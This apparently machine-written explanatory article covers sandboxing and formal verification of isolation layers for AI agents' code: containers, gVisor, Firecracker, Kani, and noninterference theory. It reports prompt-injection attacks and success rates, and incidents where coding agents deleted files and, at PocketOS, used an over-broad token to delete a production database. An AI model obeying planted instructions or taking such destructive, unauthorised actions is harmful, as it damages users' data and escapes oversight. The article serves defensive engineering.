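# Formally Verified Isolation for Running AI-Generated Code: Kernels, Hypervisors and WebAssembly Sandboxes

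## What does it mean to run a model's code in isolation?

Formally verified isolation means confining an untrusted program with software that has a computer-checked mathematical proof of correctness. This software is the *isolation layer*. It keeps the program from reading or changing anything outside its allotted memory, devices and channels, and from using up resources that other programs need. The confined program, which may be a whole virtual machine, is the *guest*. Researchers worked on such proofs long before language models existed, but AI agents have given them a new use. An agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions on a computer, and many of those actions involve running code that the model has just written and nobody has read.

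### One step of an agent

Suppose a user asks which products had declining sales this quarter, and the figures sit in a database file. The model cannot open the file. It turns text into text, and as Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, explain in their account of OpenAI's agent platform, it can only propose an action for other software to carry out. The exchange runs like this:

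1. The surrounding program, often called the harness, sends the model a prompt with the question and a description of the available tools, among them a command line.
2. The model returns a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and gives its input. Here the input is a short Python script that queries the database.
3. The harness runs the script and captures whatever it prints, error messages included.
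4. The harness appends that output to the prompt and queries the model again.

If the script misspelt a column name, for example, the model writes another script. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary message. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the same loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of tool calls. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) had already proposed that every action be Python code and that the model receive the result of running it as its next observation.

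Isolation applies at step 3, the only step that affects the computer, but it may not cover every tool. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers the command-line tool that Codex provides, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. An agent described as sandboxed may therefore make some tool calls outside the sandbox.

### Why treat the script as hostile?

Most scripts do roughly what the user wanted, but a person can't read commands as fast as an agent may run them. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a lightweight sandbox for developers' machines, estimates that an agent may run commands dozens of times a minute.

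Some scripts are simply wrong. In September 2026, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* relayed a TechRadar story about an agent that was rebuilding a test environment. The test folder contained junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live files and deleted about 48,000 in under two minutes. The story is second-hand, but the mistake is easy to make.

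Other scripts follow an attacker's instructions. In *prompt injection*, the attacker plants these instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) argues that the problem may never be completely fixed, because a language model does not internally separate instructions from data; it predicts the next token from all the text so far. The post recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that a security company found a file of fake engineering guidelines on a customer's computer, written to make a coding agent install a malicious package.

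*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts on 13 models from 2025. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The paper treats these figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because the contestants could see the whole preceding conversation, which real attackers usually can't. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

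Finally, training may have given the model an aim that its developers did not intend, leading it to pursue something neither the user nor an attacker asked for. How likely this is remains contested. It hardly matters for the design of an isolation layer, because a script that deletes files by accident can be identical to one that deletes them on purpose. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends assuming that the model is compromised and placing hard limits in the software around it. The proofs go further and assume that the guest can run any instructions.

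### What the hardware provides

A processor runs code at one of several privilege levels. On Arm chips, applications normally run at level 0, the operating-system kernel at level 1 and a hypervisor at level 2. A *hypervisor* is software that runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. Intel and AMD processors have a similar arrangement under other names. Code at the lowest level can do arithmetic and use the memory that the kernel has mapped for it. If it attempts an instruction that would reconfigure the machine, the processor raises a fault and passes control to the kernel. A program that needs a file or a network connection executes a system call, an instruction that raises the privilege level and jumps to an address the kernel has fixed in advance. The program controls when it makes the call and with what arguments, but not which code runs next.

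Memory protection relies on page tables. The addresses in a program are virtual, and the processor splits each one into a page number and an offset, then looks up the page number in a table to find the corresponding block of physical memory, called a *frame*. With pages of 4,096 bytes, the virtual address 0x5A3C means byte 0xA3C of page 5. If the table maps page 5 to frame 0x9F, the access is to physical address 0x9FA3C. If the table has no entry for page 5, the processor raises a fault. A program cannot address a frame that its table leaves out, so two programs whose tables share no frames cannot touch each other's memory. This holds only while neither can edit the tables, so the kernel must keep them in frames that no program can write to.

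Virtual machines need one more layer, because the guest is then an entire operating system that manages page tables of its own. *Stage-two translation* is a second set of page tables, under the hypervisor's control. The guest's tables turn a virtual address into what the guest treats as a physical one, and the hypervisor's tables turn that into a real one. Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems*, the English version of a Japanese survey from 2012, describe an older software method as well, in which the hypervisor caught page faults and kept "shadow" tables. With hardware support the idea fits in a line. Write S1 for the guest's mapping and S2 for the hypervisor's. An access to virtual address v reaches

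S2(S1(v)),

and whatever S1 may be, the result lies in the range of S2. A guest can fill its own tables with nonsense and still reach only the frames that the hypervisor has put into S2.

Devices can bypass these protections through *direct memory access* (DMA). A network card or disk controller reads and writes physical memory without going through the processor's page tables, so a guest that controls one could use it to overwrite the kernel. The *IOMMU* (SMMU on Arm) prevents this by placing another translation table between the device and memory. Privileged software must also fill in that table correctly.

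None of these mechanisms controls how long an operation takes, so guests that share a processor can leak information through timing. Hashimoto and colleagues cite an attack of this general kind between virtual machines on Amazon's cloud.

### Where the boundary can go

Designers can put the isolation boundary in several places. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) mentions WebAssembly engines, system-call interception, microkernels and lightweight hypervisors among the options for agents.

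- Language runtime: a WebAssembly engine, for example, translates the guest into machine code whose memory accesses stay inside an allotted region, so the translation has to be right.
- Process: the operating system gives the guest its own page tables and can restrict its system calls. Containers work this way, and since they all share the host's kernel, one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out.
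- Kernel: a *microkernel*, reduced to memory protection, scheduling and message passing, runs drivers and services outside itself and so exposes much less privileged code to the guest.
- Hypervisor: each guest has a kernel of its own inside a virtual machine, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor.

The choice of isolation mechanism determines the size of the *trusted computing base* (TCB), which is everything that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. The term comes from the US Department of Defense. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, the mechanism enforcing access must resist tampering, be impossible for the programs it controls to bypass, and be small enough to check completely. Process sandboxes on Linux have trouble meeting the size requirement. Wang and Zheng state that Sandlock trusts the host kernel and that kernel vulnerabilities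 and side channels are out of scope. Trusting the kernel is a normal assumption but a large one, because Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. Verified kernels attempt to replace this assumption with a mathematical proof.

### Specifications, refinement and proof tools

Such a theorem needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the code may do. Take a tiny piece of a kernel, the operation that hands out a free frame of memory. Its specification describes the state as a set F of free frames:

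- If F is empty, return "none" and leave F as it is.
- Otherwise return some member of F and remove that member from F.

Here is a program for the job. It stores F as a list of true and false values, one for each frame.

```python
def alloc(free):
    for i in range(len(free)):
        if free[i]:
            free[i] = False
            return i
    return None
```

The program always picks the lowest free frame, which is permitted because the specification allows any free frame. This relation is called *refinement*. Every behaviour of the concrete system is also a behaviour of its abstract specification, but the specification may allow behaviours that the system never shows. A proof of *functional correctness* shows that, for every input, code does only what its specification allows.

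Testing cannot establish that, because with 64 frames the list has 2^64 possible values, about 18 billion billion. The proof takes a few lines. Whenever the loop reaches position i, every earlier entry is false. If `free[i]` is true, then i belongs to F, and setting the entry to false removes exactly that member. If the loop runs to the end, every entry is false, so F is empty and "none" is the right answer. Without the line `free[i] = False`, two successive calls would return the same frame and two guests would share memory. The proof would fail because i would still be in F after the call.

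Even the correct version leaks information, because a guest that receives frame 7 learns that frames 0 to 6 are taken. The specification allows this, so the functional correctness proof doesn't rule it out. Secrecy needs a separate property, *noninterference*, which means that one party's actions don't affect what another party can observe.

Proofs about real kernels are far too long to check by eye. A *proof assistant*, such as Isabelle/HOL or Rocq (formerly Coq), is a program that checks each step of a proof written with human or AI help. Readers then need to trust only the checker and the statement of the theorem, not the proof's author. In 2012, Hashimoto and colleagues compared three ways to verify operating systems and ranked proof assistants best for the range of properties they can handle but worst for the labour they require. According to their survey, the first kernel whose program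 was verified directly was Kit, which had about 300 lines of machine language for a computer that was never built.

An *SMT solver*, such as Z3, decides automatically whether a logical formula can be satisfied. To use one on the allocator, an engineer writes a formula that only a counterexample can satisfy, meaning a list for which `alloc` returns i although `free[i]` was false. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such list exists. The engineer writes no proof steps, but usually has to supply the fact about earlier entries that lets the solver handle the loop. On hard formulas the solver may run out of time or return "unknown". It is also a large program, and anyone who relies on its answer has to trust the solver unless it produces a proof that a simpler program can check.

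### Proving something about programs nobody has read

How can anyone prove that a script which an agent will write next week cannot escape? In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that seems to forbid it. No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, except for trivial properties that all programs have or none do. Take "deletes the user's files". Given any program P, one could write a second program that simulates P harmlessly and deletes the files if the simulation ever finishes. An algorithm that could decide whether the second program deletes anything would thereby decide whether P halts, and Alan Turing's work of 1936 rules that out. (A real computer has finite memory, so in principle an exhaustive search would settle the matter, over more states than anyone could ever visit.)

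Isolation proofs avoid the obstacle because they are about the kernel. Rice's theorem excludes a single method that works on all programs. It does not stop people from proving something about one particular program, especially one they wrote with the proof in mind. The guest appears in the theorem only as a variable:

> For every guest g, and every state s that the kernel can reach while running g, Inv(s) holds.

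Inv is an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout. Roughly, it requires that all the translation tables for the guest and its devices map only to frames allotted to that guest, and that the guest cannot write to any frame that holds a table.

The proof shows that Inv holds when the kernel finishes starting up and that every later step preserves it. When the processor executes any guest instruction at low privilege, the hardware lets it change only the guest's registers and the frames the guest's tables allow, so the tables stay intact and Inv still holds. When the guest enters the kernel through a system call or a fault, its registers may hold any values. Functional correctness covers the kernel code for every input, so it remains to show that each operation in the specification preserves Inv. A device accesses memory through the IOMMU's table, and the proof treats that access like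 a guest instruction.

The proof holds without anyone analysing the guest or the model that wrote it, because it covers every guest, including the cleverer ones that a more capable model produces. Such a model can still have a better chance of finding a place where the real machine differs from the mathematical description, such as a processor flaw, a timing channel or a misconfigured device. The theorem assumes there are no such differences, so the proof doesn't protect against them.

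### Harm inside the boundary

A theorem that holds for every guest also holds for harmful ones, and it cannot be used to tell which guests are harmful.

Proper isolation would have stopped the agent that followed junctions out of its test folder, provided the live files lay outside the boundary. It might not have prevented an incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to the founder's account in Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, a coding agent working in a staging environment hit a problem with credentials and used an access token whose powers were much wider than its intended purpose. With one call to the company's cloud provider, it deleted a storage volume that held the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle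 I was given'*, which also relies on the founder. The same agent in a perfectly verified virtual machine, with the same token and a network connection to the provider, could still have deleted the database, because the request uses only channels that the guest is allowed to use.

Data can leave the same way. Wang and Zheng point to steps that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a connection to the outside. Confining the process cannot prevent that combination, because legitimate work often needs all three at once. They propose splitting the task into separately confined stages, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never receives that content. Xu and colleagues describe another precaution in OpenAI's hosted containers. The container holds only placeholders for passwords and tokens, and a proxy outside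 it inserts the real ones for approved destinations. An isolation layer can keep a guest from bypassing either arrangement, but somebody still has to decide what to approve. At PocketOS, the cloud provider would presumably have been an approved destination, so the proxy would have attached the token to the request that deleted the database. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the loss.

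## What do AI agents run their code on today, and how much of it is verified?

Most agents run their code on ordinary Linux systems, using restricted processes and containers, a user-space kernel called gVisor, or small virtual machines. None of these has a proof of isolation, though engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, have used a formal tool to check parts of Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines. We can see what each mechanism has to get right by following one system call, the `openat` that the script in the sales example uses to open the file `sales.db`.

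### Containers

A container is a group of processes to which Linux shows a separate view of the system. *Namespaces* supply the view. In its own mount namespace, for example, a process finds only the directories that the container's creator put there. *Seccomp* filters system calls, and *Landlock* lets a program without administrator rights give up access to parts of the file system before it runs something risky. The call goes like this:

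1. The script executes the system-call instruction, and the processor jumps to the host kernel at kernel privilege.
2. The kernel runs the seccomp filter, a short program that sees the number of the call and the values in the registers. For the file name, the register holds only a memory address, which the filter can't follow. It can refuse `openat` altogether, but it can't single out `sales.db`.
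3. The kernel looks up the name in the process's mount namespace and checks the file permissions and any Landlock rules.
4. The kernel's file-system code opens the file and returns a number that the script uses to read from it.

Everything after the first instruction runs in the host kernel with full privilege, and Docker's default filter still allows 361 system calls unconditionally, according to *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026).

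Sandlock, the developer-machine sandbox by Wang and Zheng, combines both features in about 7,000 lines of Rust. Landlock and seccomp enforce every rule the user can set in advance, and a supervisor process handles the rest, such as which internet address a program may contact. To avoid a race, the supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If it checked the address in the program's memory and then let the kernel continue, another thread could change the address before the kernel read it again.

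### gVisor

gVisor, which Google uses internally for many services, puts a second kernel between the script and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is a Go program that runs as a user-level process and reimplements system calls, memory management and signals. When the script calls `openat`, gVisor intercepts the call and hands it to the Sentry. According to gVisor's documentation, the Sentry never passes a guest's call through to the host kernel, although it makes some host calls of its own.

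In the original design, the Sentry could not open host files. It had to send a request to a separate process, the Gofer, and this was slow. A post from gVisor (2023) announced a new default, directfs, which gives the Sentry direct access to the container's files. Now the Sentry looks up `sales.db` in its own model of the file system and issues a restricted `openat` to the host, whose kernel opens the file.

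This speedup requires the Sentry's own filter to permit `openat`. For this reason, the developers of Dangerzone, a tool that converts suspicious documents into safe ones, turned directfs off in September 2024. They turned it back on the next month because disabling it caused trouble on some hardened Linux systems.

gVisor's *Security Model* gives two principles: the Sentry intercepts the application's calls, and the Sentry itself gets only a restricted set of host calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 84 of these. An attacker who took over the Sentry would therefore control a user-level process with 84 calls available, and would still face the host kernel.

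### Firecracker and other microVMs

KVM is the part of the Linux kernel that makes Linux a hypervisor. It sets up the processor's virtualization features and fills in the stage-two tables. A second program, the *virtual machine monitor* (VMM), emulates the disk and network card. Firecracker is a VMM from AWS, written in Rust, for *microVMs*, which are virtual machines with few emulated devices that start in a fraction of a second. Here `openat` takes a longer route:

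1. The call enters the guest's own Linux kernel, which has kernel privilege only inside the virtual machine.
2. The guest kernel looks up `sales.db` on its virtual disk. If the disk blocks it needs are already in memory, the call ends here and the host does nothing.
3. Otherwise the guest's disk driver writes a request for the blocks into a queue in memory that it shares with Firecracker, in a format called VirtIO. It then signals the device, which makes the processor leave the virtual machine and enter KVM, in the host kernel.
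4. KVM wakes a Firecracker thread. At user privilege, this thread reads the request, checks it against the guest's input/output allowance and reads the blocks from a disk-image file with a normal system call.
5. The host kernel fetches the data, and Firecracker puts it into the guest's memory.

The host never receives the file name. Each Firecracker process runs exactly one microVM, according to the design document quoted on the blog of Kani (2022), a verification project at AWS. Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun are also virtual machine monitors that run on KVM.

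Microsoft's Hyperlight removes the guest kernel as well. It is an open-source library that an application embeds to run one small program in a virtual machine, on KVM or Windows' hypervisor. The virtual machine has no operating system to handle system calls such as `openat`, and the program can call only functions that the application's developer has registered. A registered function that opens files runs outside the virtual machine with the application's privileges, so it is part of the trusted computing base. The interface is tiny, but programs have to be built for it or run on a WebAssembly engine inside the virtual machine.

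| Mechanism | What looks up `sales.db` | Privilege of that code | What the host kernel receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Host kernel | Kernel | The guest's own call |
| gVisor | The Sentry | User | A restricted call from the Sentry |
| Firecracker | Guest's kernel | Kernel, inside the virtual machine only | Reads of a disk image |
| Hyperlight | A function in the host application | User | Whatever that function requests |

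### Which agents use which

Coding agents on people's own computers mostly share the host's kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) places the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build in a group that relies on either the operating system or a language runtime. Open-source tools in this group use Landlock, bubblewrap (which sets up namespaces) or Seatbelt, a macOS mechanism that restricts what a process may do. Hosted services more often use microVMs. E2B and Vercel Sandbox run on Firecracker microVMs, as do AWS Lambda and Fargate. Docker Sandboxes also uses microVMs, but runs them on the user's machine.

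Prasakis compiled this list while building a rival product, and such lists go out of date quickly. Many users don't have any of these protections. In his informal survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited them through his own networks and warns against generalizing from the figure.

### Five sandboxes on one server

The most detailed comparison so far is the preprint by Andronchik and Lokhmakov. They installed five products with default settings on one rented server and tested what each allowed and revealed. They also searched public records for vulnerabilities, patches and fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks). Their counts of CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) cover the 24 months to 20 May 2026.

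| Engine (product tested) | Host calls allowed | Host details leaked, of 28 probes | CVEs | CVEs that might let a guest reach the host | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker (e2b) | 55 | 0 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor (arrakis) | Filtered on 32 of 33 threads; number unknown | 1 | 2 | 1 | 18 targets, compiled but not run |
| libkrun (microsandbox) | No filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
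| gVisor | 84 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Continuous |
| runc (Daytona) | No filter | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 targets |

The container row shows no filter because Daytona started its containers in a privileged mode that switches off Docker's default one. runc, the program that starts the containers, does not require this mode. The row may also be out of date, since Prasakis notes that Daytona moved its code into private repositories in June 2026 and lists microVMs among its mechanisms.

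Firecracker has the shortest list of permitted host calls, yet both of its recent flaws were of the serious kind. The flaws were in Firecracker's own code, and a filter on host calls only limits what an attacker can do after taking over that code. According to the study, nobody had published a complete attack based on either flaw. The study describes them as Firecracker's first of this class, although the study's own history lists a potential one from before 2021.

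The study also counts how many of 14 kernel and device features with a bad security history a guest can reach: 5 in gVisor, 7 in e2b, 11 in both microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in arrakis. This measure is harder to use because a system call in a microVM reaches the guest's own kernel, so a high count is only weak evidence that the host is exposed.

The study gives about 85,000 lines of Rust for Firecracker, 72,000 for libkrun and 310,000 lines of Go for runc. All of them also need the host's Linux kernel, which had roughly 3,500 CVEs in the same two years, many of them in code that a sandboxed guest can't reach. A microVM or gVisor helps by reducing how much of the kernel a guest can exercise directly. But the trusted computing base still includes the whole kernel, because a fault anywhere in it can corrupt the rest.

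The study assumes one operator running untrusted code on their own server. It excludes timing channels and attacks between customers, so its results aren't enough to determine which engine a cloud provider should choose.

### What Kani checks in Firecracker

Kani is an open-source tool from AWS that checks Rust programs by *bounded model checking*. An engineer writes a harness, which looks like a unit test except that the inputs can take any value. Kani unrolls each loop up to a fixed number of rounds k, translates the resulting program into a logical formula, and has a solver search for a solution to

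(the program's steps, up to k rounds) and (at least one assertion fails).

As with the frame allocator, a solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the assertions hold for every input the harness allows. Kani also asserts that no loop needs more than k iterations, so verification fails if the bound is too small.

Unrolling loops can make verification slow even for tiny functions. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, describe Firecracker's function for the greatest common divisor, a three-line loop that needs at most 93 rounds on 64-bit numbers. Kani did not finish verifying the unrolled version within an hour. When the engineers supplied a loop invariant, verification took 0.54 seconds, but it proved only that the result is positive, because the solver couldn't derive that the result divides both inputs.

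Firecracker's harnesses concentrate on two components. One is the rate limiter, which stops a guest from taking more than its share of disk and network capacity. It gives each guest a budget of tokens, one per byte, that refills at a fixed rate. Let r be the time needed to earn one token, t the time since the last refill and n the number of tokens that the code adds. The property is

0 ≤ t − n·r < r,

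which means that the guest receives every whole token it has earned and no more. To cover all timings, the harness replaces the system clock with a stub that returns any time no earlier than the previous one.

According to a post from Kani (2023), the engineers expected the check to succeed because they had already proved on paper that the code handled leftover time correctly, but the check failed. If r is 1.5 nanoseconds and t is 11, the code adds 7 tokens, which take 10.5 nanoseconds to earn, but its integer division rounded this down and recorded only 10 as used. The paper proof had confused rounding down with rounding up. The guest could use the other half-nanosecond again at the next refill, and with suitable timing it could in some cases exceed its limit by up to 0.01%. This excess hardly matters in practice, but the error is a good example of what testing and human proofreading both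 miss.

The other component is the VirtIO code, which reads requests written by the guest. The harness fills the guest's memory with arbitrary bytes, which fits the assumption that the guest is hostile. It checks one rule of the VirtIO standard, which is that Firecracker must send any interrupt the guest has asked for after a particular request. Other harnesses check that the code never stops with a runtime error. These exposed a bug that let a guest crash Firecracker at boot by placing part of a queue at an address reserved for devices. To keep the formula manageable, the engineers fixed the queue's addresses and treated the guest's memory as a single block, which is how Firecracker arranges it for guests under 2 GB.

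Kani found six bugs, five in the rate limiter and one in the VirtIO code, and AWS's *How Open Source Projects are Using Kani to Write Better Software* says the team fixed them all. In August 2023, Firecracker ran 27 harnesses on every code change, in about 15 minutes. In 2026, Delmas and colleagues reported 34 harnesses, which took 21 minutes to run. A 2025 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, presented a similar proof for VirtIO code that several VMMs can share.

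### Why this is not a proof of isolation

Unlike an isolation theorem, the harnesses cover only selected functions, one at a time, under stated assumptions. Delmas and colleagues warn that if no input satisfies an assumption, the harness succeeds without checking anything. Kani also assumes that unverified stubs, such as the one for the clock, are correct.

Kani's *Getting started* page also lists concurrency as an unsupported Rust feature. A real guest keeps running while Firecracker reads its memory, so it could change a value between two reads of the same address. The harness does not cover this case because it sets the bytes to arbitrary values only once, so both reads return the same value.

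Even a complete proof of Firecracker would not prove that guests are isolated from each other. Firecracker emulates devices, but KVM controls the stage-two page tables, and a mistake in those tables could expose one guest's memory to another without any Firecracker code running. According to Firecracker's README, its security depends on a well-configured Linux host. Nobody has proved the standard Linux kernel correct, or the version of KVM that ships with it. On its newest servers, AWS has moved control of the stage-two tables into a small, separate component with its own proof, described in AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine*.

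### The case for hardened, unproved systems

Compatibility is the most obvious reason to use these sandboxes. A microVM boots an ordinary Linux kernel, so the packages an agent installs will generally work. gVisor is slightly less compatible because its Sentry reports some newer system calls as not implemented. These sandboxes also start quickly. Wang and Zheng list start-up times of about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 30 for bubblewrap and similar tools, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. The figures come from Sandlock's own developers, but even 300 milliseconds is tolerable for most tasks.

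The software also changes quickly. Firecracker's developers typically release a version every month or two, so a full proof would need regular updates. The Kani harnesses stay current because they run automatically with each change.

Developers of these engines usually fix flaws quickly. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released a patch on the day they announced each flaw, and runc did so for all but one. gVisor's developers released four recent fixes between 165 and 458 days before the flaws got CVE numbers. But products built on these engines still have to install the patches. arrakis had stayed on the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, through 12 newer releases, and the default set-up for self-hosted e2b lacked a Firecracker fix that was at least 44 days old. An operator can gain more from installing updates promptly than from switching engines.

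Fuzzing gives some evidence about unreported flaws, though how much is debatable. In AWS's library for the QUIC network protocol, nearly 17 million fuzzing runs missed a bug that Kani found in 20 seconds, but fuzzing found another bug in less than a minute. The table's "none" for Firecracker covers only public fuzzing. Delmas and colleagues list two Firecracker bugs that fuzzing had missed, which implies that someone had fuzzed it.

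Wide use also helps, because more people run into faults and more researchers look for them. Firecracker and gVisor are both widely used. libkrun's record of zero CVEs is much weaker evidence, because with no public fuzzing and no published study of its flaws, it may just mean that few people have looked.

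## How is isolation defined mathematically?

An isolation theorem needs an exact definition of isolation, and researchers took several attempts to get one right.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Suppose guests A and B share a machine. B has confidentiality if A cannot learn B's data, integrity if A cannot change it, and availability if A cannot deprive B of the memory and processor time B is due.

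Integrity is the easiest property to state because it concerns a single run. After each step that A takes, we compare the memory before and after, and check that A had permission to write to every location that changed. Confidentiality requires comparing two runs. If A runs a command and gets the answer 7, that run alone doesn't show whether the 7 depends on B's data. We need a second run in which B does something else to see whether the answer changes.

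### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, chose as the second run the same sequence of commands with one group's commands removed. Write out(w, u) for what user u sees after a sequence of commands w, and P(w) for w without the commands of group G. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every w and every u in G′,

out(w, u) = out(P(w), u).

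Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restated this with an explicit policy. Every action x has an owner, called a domain, and u → v means that the policy lets domain u influence domain v. Every domain may influence itself. The machine starts in state s₀, and three functions describe it:

- step(s, x) is the state that follows when action x happens in state s.
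- run(s, α) is the state after a whole sequence of actions α.
- output(s, x) is what action x returns to its owner.

The function purge(α, v) deletes from α every action whose owner may not influence v. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every action x with owner v,

output(run(s₀, α), x) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), x).

Here is a small machine with two guests, A and B, and a scheduler. Its state has three variables: a is A's memory, b is B's memory, and turn records which guest may run. At the start, a and b are 0 and it is A's turn.

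- `put_A(k)` stores the number k in a, and `get_A` returns a.
- `put_B(k)` and `get_B` do the same with b.
- `tick`, which belongs to the scheduler, passes the turn to the other guest.

A guest can issue commands at any time, but commands issued outside its turn change nothing and return nothing. The policy allows the scheduler to influence both guests, but neither guest may influence the other or the scheduler.

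Suppose the sequence is `put_A(5)`, `tick`, `put_B(7)`, `tick`. If A then runs `get_A`, it receives 5. Purging for A removes `put_B(7)`, and after the three remaining actions `get_A` still returns 5. The definition requires the two results to match for every sequence of actions, and so for any program that B might run. *Proof of Separability* (Rushby, 1982) had already described isolation similarly, as behaviour that a user cannot distinguish from that of a private machine.

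The missing edge from B to A keeps B's data secret from A and keeps B from corrupting anything A can see. It also partly protects A's availability. If B could use up a shared pool of memory and make A's next request fail, A's output would differ between the two runs, which the formula forbids. But a machine that never gives A a turn and returns nothing to anyone also satisfies the formula, so guaranteeing that A will run requires a separate theorem.

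### Checking one step at a time

There are infinitely many sequences to compare. As Noce (2026) explains in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection of machine-checked proofs, verifiers therefore want a sufficient condition on individual actions. *Unwinding conditions* meet this need. The verifier first chooses a view for each domain, meaning the part of the state that the domain's observations may depend on. Rushby's three conditions must then hold for all states s and t and every domain u:

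- Output consistency: if view(u, s) = view(u, t), then output(s, x) = output(t, x) for every action x that u owns.
- Step consistency: if view(u, s) = view(u, t), then view(u, step(s, x)) = view(u, step(t, x)) for every action x, whoever owns it.
- Local respect: if the owner of x may not influence u, then view(u, step(s, x)) = view(u, s).

For the two-guest machine, let A's view be `a` and `turn`, B's view be `b` and `turn`, and the scheduler's view be `turn` alone. Output consistency holds for A because the result of `get_A` depends only on `a` and `turn`. Step consistency holds because two states with the same `a` and `turn` still agree on both after any action. `put_A(k)` has the same effect in both states, `tick` flips `turn` in both, and B's commands change neither variable. Local respect holds because B's commands leave A's view unchanged. The checks for B are the same with the names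 swapped, and no guest command changes the scheduler's view.

To see why this settles every run, imagine two copies of the machine. The first receives α and the second receives purge(α, A). A's view is the same in both at the start. Now go through α one action at a time:

1. If the action's owner may influence A, both copies perform it. Step consistency keeps the two views equal.
2. If the owner may not influence A, only the first copy performs it. Local respect says that A's view there does not change, so the two views are still equal.

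The views therefore match at the end of α, by induction on its length, and output consistency implies that A's next output matches too.

The conditions can also expose unsafe features. Suppose a designer adds a `yield` command that lets B give up its turn early. The command changes whose turn it is, which is part of A's view, so local respect fails. B could signal to A by choosing when to yield. The designer can remove the command or declare the leak in the policy by adding an edge from B to A.

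### Adding a shared counter

The machine is no longer secure if the kernel keeps a count n of all successful `put` commands and gives A a command `count_A` that returns it. After `tick`, `put_B(7)`, `tick`, `count_A` returns 1, but after the purged sequence `tick`, `tick`, it returns 0.

Which condition fails depends on the view that the verifier chose:

| What A can do with n | A's view | Condition that fails | Reason |
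|---|---|---|---|
| Read it | a, turn, n | Local respect | B's `put` changes n |
| Read it | a, turn | Output consistency | States that look alike to A give different counts |
| Copy it into a, but not read it directly | a, turn | Step consistency | States that look alike to A differ after the copy |

The first row uses the natural view, since A can see n. Leaving n out of the view only moves the failure elsewhere. Rushby also proved a converse, that for every secure machine some choice of views satisfies all three conditions. A failed check may therefore mean only that the verifier chose the wrong views, but the machine leaks if no choice works.

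B can use this leak to send A one bit per turn. In each turn, B either stores a number once or doesn't store one, and A reads the difference in the count. B can therefore leak a 128-bit encryption key to A in 128 turns.

### A guest that must go through a filter

Many agents need the network, but an operator may want every message from guest A to pass through a filter F before it reaches the network N. This policy is *intransitive* because it has the edges A → F and F → N but no edge A → N, so A may influence N only through F.

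The purge function above gives the wrong answer here, even when the filter works as intended. It removes all of A's actions from N's comparison run, so the filter has nothing to forward and the results visible to N differ. Adding the edge A → N doesn't help, because a machine that lets A bypass the filter would then pass too. Rushby adopted a repair by Haigh and Young, which deletes an action by A only if no later action by F could have passed on its effects.

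To apply the new purge, work backwards through the sequence and keep a set of domains, which at first contains only N. If an action's owner may influence some domain in the set, keep the action and add its owner to the set. Otherwise delete the action. Suppose A sends a first message, F forwards it, and A then sends a second message:

1. The second message comes first in the backward pass. A may not influence N, so the purge deletes it.
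2. F's forwarding action stays, because F may influence N. The set is now N and F.
3. A's first message stays, because A may influence F.

N may therefore learn about the first message, but the second must make no difference to what N sees.

Step consistency also has to change, because when F forwards a message, N's view changes in a way that depends on F's memory, which N cannot see. Rushby's weaker version requires N's views of two states to match after a step only if both N's view and the acting domain's view matched before it. Output consistency and local respect stay the same. Rushby checked the resulting theorem by machine, and argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was probably either false or true of very few systems.

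For a kernel, this leads to the rule that if u can write to a location that v can read, the policy must contain u → v. A kernel that follows this rule is secure, given some assumptions about how reads and writes behave. A verifier has to apply the rule to the kernel's own variables as well as to the frames in the guests' page tables. The counter n breaks the rule because B can change it and A can read it, but the policy does not contain B → A.

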